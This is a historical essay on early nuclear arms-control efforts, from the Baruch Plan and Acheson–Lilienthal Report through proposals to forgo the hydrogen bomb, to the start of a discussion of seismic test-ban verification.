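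Monitoring a treaty would have been easier in 1944 than at any time since, because no country had old stocks of fissile material to hide and inspectors would have had to watch only uranium mines and a few very large plants. The Soviets had neither an enrichment plant nor a working reactor, and the American ones were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. But an inspector who could search the Soviet Union for a hidden factory could also have mapped its arms industry for American bombers, and a Soviet inspector at Oak Ridge would have learned how to build an enrichment plant.

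## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet answer, 1946

The United States, Britain and Canada decided in November 1945 to take the issue of atomic energy to the United Nations, but they did not yet have a plan. Vannevar Bush wrote one that month for James Byrnes, the secretary of state. Zaidi and Dafoe credit him with the first American proposal to move in stages towards the United States giving up its bombs. A UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information and opening basic research to foreign scientists. Inspections would come next, while governments exchanged information on raw materials and plants, and eventually on the most secret manufacturing methods. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

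Because the plan would be carried out in stages, neither side would have to trust the other with everything at once. But at each stage one side would have to give something up first, and much of the argument in 1946 was about which side that should be.

Byrnes took a version of Bush's plan to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945. He had hoped to use the bomb as leverage, but became more cooperative when he found that it wasn't helping him. The Soviets put atomic energy last on the agenda and then, to his surprise, accepted nearly everything, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. They insisted only that the proposed UN Atomic Energy Commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Soviet Union had a veto there, whereas most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States. The Assembly set up the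 Commission in January 1946.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out what the United States should propose. Bush, Conant and Groves were members. The committee passed the technical work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that ran dams and power stations. Oppenheimer was the physicist in the group, and the others largely followed his lead.

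*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It describes how the group began by trying to design an inspection system and ended by agreeing unanimously that no treaty could rely on inspection alone.

An enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor works in much the same way whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so if states could own them, inspectors would have to establish what each state intended. By one estimate, a single uranium diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists across the country, and probably students.

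The consultants doubted that talented people would want to work as inspectors, a job that offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and might not recognise a new kind of plant. Every government would also worry that its rivals were using legal plants to prepare for illegal work, and that worry would give it a reason to cheat.

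### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits. (Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but a reactor started with enough uranium can turn it into bomb material.) The Authority would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. It would also be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives, so that it would know what to look for. States and companies could do other research, make radioactive isotopes for medicine, and operate small reactors and some power stations under licence.

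This would have made violations much easier to recognise, because inspectors would not have had to work out anyone's intentions. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. The consultants called the mere opening of such a mine a "red light". The same went for an enrichment plant or a plutonium reactor.

The Authority's geologists would still have needed to travel to survey each country for uranium, and they could return to any region when new knowledge made it worth another look. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in. The consultants did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

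The consultants argued that a secret programme large enough to be a threat, from mine to bomb, "should be impossible to hide". Over the next three years the Soviet Union built such a programme without the United States learning how far it had got. The Americans were looking from outside, and resident geologists and engineers would have had a far better chance of detecting it, so this doesn't refute the consultants. But it shows how much the scheme depended on Stalin letting those geologists and engineers in.

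A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants thought that UN guards could be little more than a token, so they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and could seize those on theirs, so no country would get far ahead.

In June 1946 the American delegate estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it began by seizing a plant, and less if it had prepared in secret. Building the Authority's plants in the Soviet Union would therefore have cut the time the Soviets needed to build a bomb from years to about a year. In return, the Soviets would have had no bomb unless they broke the treaty openly. American officials who expected their monopoly to last twenty years could reasonably have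 thought this a poor exchange. It looks better in hindsight, because the monopoly lasted only three more years.

The consultants also hoped to make licensed reactors safer by "denaturing" their fuel. This meant mixing the uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope, a variant of the same element that ordinary chemistry cannot remove. The fuel would still run a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. They estimated that a state might need two or three years to turn fuel diverted from one licensed power reactor into a few weapons.

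The public thought denaturing was a more complete solution than it was. On 9 April, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, tried to correct this in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that a country could build plants to remove the denaturant and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs in one to three years. If the country might already have such plants, they wrote, nobody should count on even a year's delay.

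Uranium can be denatured, although Zaidi and Dafoe describe denaturing as technically impossible. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 is useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it again, and most nuclear power stations now run on such fuel. But a reactor burning that fuel also makes plutonium, and no practical mixture of isotopes makes ordinary reactor plutonium unusable in a bomb. The licensed power stations would therefore have needed much closer watching than the consultants hoped.

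### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the United Nations, but soon regretted the choice. Congress and conservatives trusted Baruch, but he knew little about atomic energy and refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report.

Baruch presented his version to the Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and most of its powers but added penalties, which the treaty would fix in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter any of the five great powers could block such a penalty, so Baruch demanded an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a long debate would be too dangerous because a country that seized a plant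 could have a bomb in perhaps a year.

Baruch was vaguer than the consultants about who would own the mines. He wanted the Authority to have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the exact form of control depending on the deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as leaving mining and refining to private industry, under licence and inspection. If they are right, this weakened the best feature of the original scheme, because an inspector who found a private mine would then have to work out whether it was legal.

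Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of Baruch's plan. Baruch wanted the Authority to find out early how much uranium and thorium the world had, but so did Barnard and colleagues, who had made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Their report also set no date by which the United States had to stop making bombs. The Department of Energy's historians regard enforcement as Baruch's one major change, and the two texts mostly support that view. Much of what the Soviets disliked was already in Barnard and colleagues' report, which people remember as the generous version.

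American newspapers mostly approved of the speech. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that even the isolationist New York *Daily News*, which would have preferred an arms race, thought Baruch's plan was the best available if there had to be a plan. But delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could act as they saw fit, and even go to war, without a vote of the Security Council. A news summary of the principles of control in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* included a similar point, that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Wallace's argument seems right. A veto could have delayed a joint response, but it could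 not have protected the Soviet Union from war, the only punishment that mattered. Baruch also made it harder for himself to give way by telling the American public that the veto issue was vital.

### Gromyko's answer and the quarrel over stages

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a treaty only three pages long, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty coming into force. Violation would be a crime against humanity, which each country would punish under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure states kept the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

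Gromyko wanted the ban first and measures to enforce it afterwards. He told a committee of the Commission at the end of July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that the only guarantee of control was cooperation among nations. Since the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs in return for a Soviet promise that the Council could not enforce.

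He did make one good argument when he asked why anyone should keep stockpiling bombs if everyone agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful purposes. *Pravda* made the same objection to the stages in the American plan. Under Baruch's terms, the United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working and the punishments were in place, which might take years. Until then, the Soviets would be opening their country to surveys while the American arsenal grew.

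Wallace put the Soviet case better than the Soviets did. He wrote to Truman in July, and his criticisms became public in September. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world, yet it was asking the Soviets to show both cards immediately and would then decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

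The Soviet concessions would also have been harder to undo. The United States could destroy its bombs and later make more, since it would still have the plants and the expertise. The Soviet Union could not make a mine or factory secret again once foreigners had mapped it. The American stockpile was also tiny. Zaidi and Dafoe put it at about seven bombs in January 1946, when one military plan assumed 196. Even Truman did not know the figure, and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. Hardly any of the American negotiators, therefore, could have said how large the arsenal was, and giving it up would have been a smaller concession than they supposed.

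The Americans had something to lose before any treaty came into force. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed even to discuss the plan could save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year programme. Many officials also saw America's few bombs as the main protection for Western Europe now that the American army was going home.

One possible compromise was for the United States to stop making bombs on the day the uranium survey began, so that each side gave something up at the same time. In October 1946, however, a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that a halt in bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of Wallace's remedy, though it was a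 single conversation, recorded by somebody who worked for Baruch.

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report built on the American plan, none voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the UN Security Council. The Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, the date of the letter that sent the report to the Council.) The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council, so it went no further, although delegates continued to debate it into 1948.

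The Soviets could also see from the count roughly how they would fare in any body without a veto. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, had predicted that an international authority would probably be American in practice. Kurchatov's team in Moscow had started the first Soviet reactor five days before the vote.

### What Stalin's cables show

For decades historians had little evidence of what Stalin thought about the Baruch Plan. More recently, Sergey Radchenko obtained cables between Stalin and Molotov from the last three months of 1946, which David Holloway analyses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

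On 12 October Skobeltsyn wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

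The Americans replied that Molotov's own proposals contained no international control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, and asked only that the inspection of atomic energy be separate from the inspection of ordinary arms reductions, because atomic inspection would be permanent and the other temporary. On 14 December a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on reducing armaments that used most of Molotov's wording.

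These cables are weak evidence that Stalin was moving towards inspection. He accepted the word and edited the details, but the inspectors would have worked under a body where he had a veto, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he expected to let them into a Soviet plant. Holloway argues that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so he needed a Soviet alternative that sounded reasonable. Holloway does not think the cables show that either man believed an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

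Stalin's other decisions fit this explanation. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he did not slow it down during the negotiations. Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. A recollection that late may be unreliable, and Gromyko may have wanted to spread the blame, but the admission is unflattering to him because he had presented the Soviet ban as a serious offer.

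### Could a different plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Stalin wanted his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Powerful Americans wanted to keep theirs, both to deter the Soviet army and for diplomatic leverage. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. No order for carrying out the plan's stages suited both governments, and the trade-off between transparency and security was severe. Policymaking in Washington was also confused, but Zaidi and Dafoe do not think clearer policymaking would have saved the plan.

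Some of these causes could have changed more easily than others. Much of the American reluctance rested on Groves's forecast that the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb. He was confident partly because he was secretly buying up the world's uranium, and he claimed in December 1945 that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of output. Because the purchases were secret, few people could question his forecast. With a better estimate, Truman would have had more reason to bargain. Better information seems unlikely to have changed Stalin's mind, because he already expected the Americans to keep their bomb and was not especially afraid of an arms race.

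Zaidi and Dafoe suggest five very different sets of circumstances that might have led to international control:

- The Soviet Union might have settled for being the junior power. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.
- The two countries might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, because the Soviets were less expansionist or the Americans more tolerant.
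- They might have been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Leaders on both sides might have been far more worried about a nuclear arms race and its long-term dangers.
- The United States might have destroyed the Soviet programme or forced Moscow to abandon it.

The suggestion about Stalin's death is the least far-fetched, since it needs only one event and he did fall seriously ill that October. But Zubok offers it as speculation, and Stalin's successors would have inherited the same army, spies' reports and fear of American bombers. Nuclear equality would have required the Soviets to build a bomb first, so it could have helped only with a later agreement to limit or give up weapons that both sides had. Destroying the Soviet programme would have preserved the American monopoly, but would not by itself have produced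 an agreement. The remaining possibilities are a different Soviet leadership, a milder rivalry or much more frightened leaders, and a negotiator in 1946 could not have brought about any of them.

Some writers think agreement was closer. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, writes that for a brief time in 1946 the abolition of the bomb "seemed within reach". He blames the failure on Soviet opposition and Americans' growing faith in their atomic monopoly, and quotes Baruch saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". The quotation is good evidence that Baruch was not looking for a compromise, but weaker evidence that one was available. Williams agrees that Stalin would not have accepted a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might have preserved the American lead, even briefly.

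The American side probably had more room to compromise early in 1946 than later. In February, news broke that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic project. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that after this it would have been "political suicide" for Truman to give up the atomic monopoly on the basis of trust, according to a Times Higher Education review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009). A proposal in the autumn of 1945 would have avoided that problem, but Stalin would still have been an obstacle, and the reviewer remarks that Moscow had no equivalent of Henry Stimson.

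Craig and Radchenko's deeper explanation is that neither state could accept even a 1 percent chance of the other cheating. Suppose a state gains 1 from a treaty that both sides keep, compared with having no treaty, and loses L if the other side cheats successfully. If the chance of successful cheating is q, the treaty's expected value is (1 − q) − qL, which is positive only when q is below 1/(1 + L). A state that refuses a treaty with a 1 percent risk is therefore treating the harm from being cheated as at least 99 times the benefit of the treaty.

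Such caution is hard to justify for the weapons of 1946. Baruch himself presumed that "no nation would think of starting a war with only one bomb". A cheater would have needed a sizeable arsenal to be confident of winning a war, and a programme of that size would have been easier to find. If leaders really were so unwilling to take risks, it was probably more because they distrusted each other than because of what a few hidden bombs could do. In that case, better monitoring alone might not have satisfied them, since no inspection system in 1946 could have achieved 99 percent.

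The Baruch Plan was not a missed opportunity, if a missed opportunity requires an alternative that both sides preferred to no agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 both Truman's administration and Stalin's government were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Monitoring was the more manageable problem, since an Authority with access to mines and large plants could probably have given some warning, but neither government wanted to accept the political consequences of that access.

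### Keeping the monopoly by force

Some Americans thought there was another way to stop a Soviet bomb. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that the country needed either an enforceable world agreement outlawing atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for itself and its dependable allies. If the agreement failed, someone would have to stop the Soviets from building a bomb for that supremacy to last.

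Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to do this. In 1947, the political scientist James Burnham proposed that the United States subvert the Soviet state and, if that failed, bomb its military targets. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States demand that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan, and bomb its atomic plants if it refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise known for his pacifism, also wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. A member of one of his audiences later recalled him recommending an attack.

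The argument had some logic if war between the two powers was coming anyway, as its supporters thought likely. Such a war would be far worse once both had the bomb, and the chance to prevent this would soon be gone. The two powers instead kept an armed peace for forty years, though nobody could have known in 1947 that they would.

Truman's government had several reasons not to attack the Soviet atomic program. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles. The United States also could not carry one out. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, with too few crews and aircraft ready to deliver them. The Soviet atomic sites were far apart, and American planners did not know where most of them were.

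An attack would probably have started a general war in Europe. The Soviet army kept 175 divisions after it demobilised, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers on the continent. Zaidi and Dafoe infer from American war plans that the Soviets would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They roughly estimate that millions of Soviet citizens would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries.

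American overconfidence also mattered. One war plan assumed that the US monopoly would most probably last until 1956, and many officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. If they had known how close the Soviets were to a bomb, more of them might have wanted an agreement, but more might also have wanted a war.

Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953, after hearing of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. This must be a mistake, because the Soviet Union first tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953 and Truman had left office in January. Eisenhower was president at the time of the test, and the Soviets had by then been able to retaliate with atomic bombs for several years.

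Even a successful ultimatum would not have removed the need for inspection. If Stalin had promised under threat to stop his programme, the United States would still have had to check by sending inspectors to the mines and factories he refused to open in 1946. If it had bombed the plants it knew about, Soviet scientists could have started again elsewhere in secret. The United States would have had to keep watching, and stay ready to attack again, for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly. Nobody was proposing to threaten Britain, which was also building a bomb and tested it in October 1952.

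## The proposed pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, both it and the United States had that weapon, so it was too late to agree not to develop it. But neither had a hydrogen bomb, and nobody was sure that one could work. For the next three years, the two governments could still have agreed not to create it. This is the closest historical match to a non-development agreement, because neither side would have had to give up a hydrogen bomb or trust a rival that had one.

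### Why a hydrogen bomb had to be tested

A hydrogen bomb gets energy from joining light nuclei (fusion) as well as from splitting heavy ones (fission). Its basic fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so designers planned to ignite it with a fission bomb. Deuterium cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fissile material, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. But *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that by February 1944, physicists at Los Alamos feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Mixing in tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, would help, but tritium was extremely hard to produce.

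In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to build this "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought the effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. But it also thought that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. Laboratory measurements had given the United States enough confidence in its uranium bomb to drop it on Hiroshima without testing the design, but nobody expected to have that much confidence in an untested Super.

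The United States could also detect tests from outside Soviet territory. On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft flying east of the Kamchatka peninsula collected radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* recounts. Truman announced the test 20 days later. A Super would be hundreds of times more powerful, so a test of one would be even harder to hide.

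A ban on testing would therefore have avoided the dispute over inspectors that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Each side would have monitored the other from its own aircraft and ground stations, which Coe and Vaynman call a "closed" deal. The Super also had no known civilian use, so neither side would have had to distinguish a peaceful programme from a military one.

### The committee's advice

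Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer in the chair. They all hoped the world could avoid the weapon and thought it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment. But the same report recommended producing more fissile material, developing atomic bombs for the battlefield, and continuing work on the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. The members disagreed about whether an American promise not to build the Super should depend on the Soviet response.

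Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought it should not. In the majority annex they warned that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and said nobody should ever produce it. They thought the Soviets might well not have one within a decade, and that if they used one, America's atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply. The committee's figures give the claim about retaliation some support. A bomb releasing 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would devastate only about 100 times the area, so a hundred atomic bombs could do similar damage.

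The majority had much weaker grounds for hoping that the American example would restrain Moscow. Acheson, by then secretary of state, discussed the idea with Oppenheimer and Conant and could not understand why they believed it. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither man ever gave a solid reason.

In a separate annex, Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build it. They thought that even without a system for policing the pledge, other countries could probably detect the test that an advanced programme would need. They also thought the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs if a country broke the pledge.

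In a few sentences, Fermi and Rabi covered detection and response, which had taken up much of the argument in 1946. They did not say what the United States should do if the Soviets refused the pledge. According to the main report, the minority's position depended on the Soviet answer, and Galison and Bernstein write that Fermi reluctantly accepted that America would have to build the Super if the Soviets did.

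They also left open which tests would count. Bundy suggests a ban on any fusion explosion large enough to send debris into the international atmosphere. That would probably have ruled out the booster test that the United States had already planned for 1951 and that the committee strongly favoured. Exempting boosters would have allowed the test, but the two governments would then have had to agree on how much fusion to permit.

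### Truman's decision

Supporters of the Super were better organised. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, had called on 5 October for a commitment comparable to the one that produced the first atomic bombs. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, also lobbied for the Super. The commissioners split three to two against it, so Truman asked for advice from Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal, who now chaired the Commission.

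By mid-January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had largely persuaded Truman. They argued that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. The three advisers met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January. According to Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice".

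Truman never considered the Fermi–Rabi pledge as an option. Bundy found no staff study of it, no evidence that Acheson had examined it, and no record of anyone asking the two physicists to explain it further. This was partly because secrecy kept the committee's members from arguing their case in public, while McMahon was writing to the president directly. The failure of the Baruch Plan also made it hard to propose an agreement without inspections. That autumn, Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any plan less binding than the American position of 1946 would cause too much dissent to be approved in time.

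Bundy thinks Truman was right to build the bomb if the only alternative was to renounce it alone, but he complains that nobody gave the president another option. That criticism seems fair, though it is hard to imagine Truman offering the Soviets a mutual pledge that winter. China had just gone communist, and the British physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed four days before the meeting to spying for the Soviets.

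### Bush's proposal to postpone the first test

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. The United States scheduled a full test, code-named Mike, for 1 November 1952.

In April 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, including Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush raised the idea of a test ban. The United States could promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same, and would be able to tell without inspections whether they kept their word. Bush called this only an illustration. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, doubted this would be useful, because an agreement without inspectors would undercut the American argument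 that inspection had to come first.

The panel then recommended postponing the Mike test. Its members argued that Truman, who was about to leave office, should not commit his successor, and that a successful test would both prove the weapon possible and spur the Soviets on. They also thought that hydrogen bombs would help the Soviets more. The United States and its allies had more large cities to lose, and the Soviets, who had less fissile material, would gain more from a weapon that produced a bigger explosion from the same amount. This gave Washington good reason to want a ban and Stalin good reason to refuse one.

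Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect tests from outside the Soviet Union, and expected the Soviets to refuse inspectors if they were ever needed. But he later defended the INF Treaty by arguing that violations only have to be detected in time to respond, and that argument would also have supported Bush's ban. American officials expected to need about 18 months after a successful Mike test to put hydrogen bombs into the stockpile, so a Soviet test would presumably have given about as much warning. Because Mike was nearly ready, the United States could also have answered a violation quickly.

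The panel had hardly any support in the government. In a September memorandum at the Truman Library (1952), an official noted that its members were unsure whether to submit a report because they feared a leak. At the Pentagon, meanwhile, Foster asked that year in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense* for a review of the thermonuclear effort, aimed at intensifying it. Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new secretary of defence, dismissed the panel's proposal in October, and Lovett even suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. Two years later, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) notes, Oppenheimer's accusers used his support for a delay against him at his security hearing.

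### The first tests

The Hiroshima bomb had the explosive force of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT. A megaton is a million tons.

| Date | Test | Yield | What the country tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (United States) | 10.4 megatons | The Teller–Ulam design, in a device of about 80 tons |
| November 1952 | King (United States) | 500 kilotons | A very large fission bomb |
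| 12 August 1953 | "Joe 4" (Soviet Union) | About 400 kilotons | A bomb that used some fusion, but not the Teller–Ulam design |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (United States) | 15 megatons | A Teller–Ulam design adaptable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet Union) | 1.6 megatons | The first Soviet bomb similar to the Teller–Ulam design |

The United States would have struggled to show that Joe 4 violated a treaty. The bomb was no more powerful than King, which used no fusion, so its yield alone would not have proved a violation. American scientists could recognise the fusion from the debris, but their government would have had to persuade others to trust a secret laboratory analysis. Moscow could also have argued that Joe 4 was a booster, not a Super.

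### How risky would waiting have been?

Strauss believed that the United States would have been at the Soviet Union's mercy if it had followed the committee's advice. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, disagreed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he compared what happened with two alternative worlds. In both, the United States forgoes the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs, and the Soviet Union ignores this restraint and tests Joe 4 in August 1953.

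In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviets still test a true superbomb in late 1955. Joe 4 alarms the Americans into a crash programme, which has better computers and more experimental data than the real one had in 1950. York expected this programme to produce a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956, at about the same time as the Soviets. A few months' difference would have mattered little, because building a stockpile takes years and the Americans had far more capacity to do it.

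York thought it most probable that the Soviets would not have built a superbomb until 1957 or 1958, because no Mike test would have shown them that a better design existed. The United States would therefore have built one first, despite starting late. In the best outcome, nobody would have built a superbomb by the time Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were in power. York gave this much less than an even chance, but thought it valuable enough to justify a small risk.

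York's reasoning depends on the Soviet Joe 4 test giving the United States about two years' warning. If the Soviets had skipped that test and gone straight to a multi-megaton one, the Americans could have started more than two years behind, with only their atomic stockpile to rely on. That stockpile was much larger than the Soviet one, so York is probably right that the country would have been safe. Bundy finds the case "persuasive technically, but not politically", because an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have badly damaged any president who had held back. A mutual ban might have limited that damage, because the president could at least have blamed the Soviets for breaking their promise.

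It is less clear how much Mike helped the Soviets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that Mike's fallout may have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel burned under strong compression. British scientists did learn this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But most later research suggests that Soviet equipment in 1952 was not good enough for this analysis. If so, postponing Mike would have protected fewer secrets than the panel hoped, though the Soviets would still have lacked proof that an explosion of that size was possible.

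### Would Stalin have accepted?

The Soviet evidence gives little reason to think a pledge would have worked. A group under the physicist Igor Tamm began working on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, well before the American debate. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to the group and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from developing the bomb. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and tried to exploit it. Documents released after the Cold War show that the Soviet government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb in February 1950, weeks after Truman's announcement. The announcement may have hurried that order, but the research was already under way.

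Sakharov's testimony almost refutes the majority annex's argument, which relied on the power of example. It is weaker evidence against the Fermi–Rabi pledge. Under a test ban, Stalin could have let his physicists continue in secret, and he would have had to break his promise visibly only when they had something to test. He might have signed on those terms, but a ban he signed for that reason would probably have lasted only until Joe 4 was ready.

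The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), is pessimistic about Washington too. He finds that the 1952 panel had almost no allies there, and has little doubt that Truman would have rejected its proposal. As with the Baruch Plan, there is no sign that either government preferred an agreement to having the weapon. But this time monitoring was not the main obstacle, and the United States would have given up little by making an offer.

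Postponing the Mike test by a few months might have improved the pledge's chances. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test, so the decision would have fallen to Eisenhower and a new Soviet leadership. But Joe 4 was nearly finished by then, and Stalin's successors tested it that August. To join a pledge, they would have had to cancel the project while the Americans kept a much larger atomic arsenal.

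The idea of a test ban soon returned. According to the *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), Atomic Energy Commissioner Murray proposed in February 1954 that the government consider a moratorium on large tests, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" that April. By then the United States had the hydrogen bomb, so a ban could only slow its further development.

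## Inspection between the superpowers, from the test ban to New START

Nine years after Nehru's appeal, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests remained legal, and the treaty did not provide for inspectors. Twenty-four years after the test ban, the Soviet Union, which had refused inspection in 1946, agreed to let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories.

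### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Public fear of fallout drove the early campaign for a ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the three nuclear powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from their debris, as the Americans had done in 1949. A well-contained underground test releases little or no debris, so a distant observer has to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

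An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so every seismometer should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Earthquakes also tend to put more energy into slow waves along the surface, and many start far deeper than anyone can drill. *Seismic methods for verifying nuclear test bans* lists location, depth and spectral character (the mix of fast and slow vibrations) as ways to tell explosions from earthquakes.

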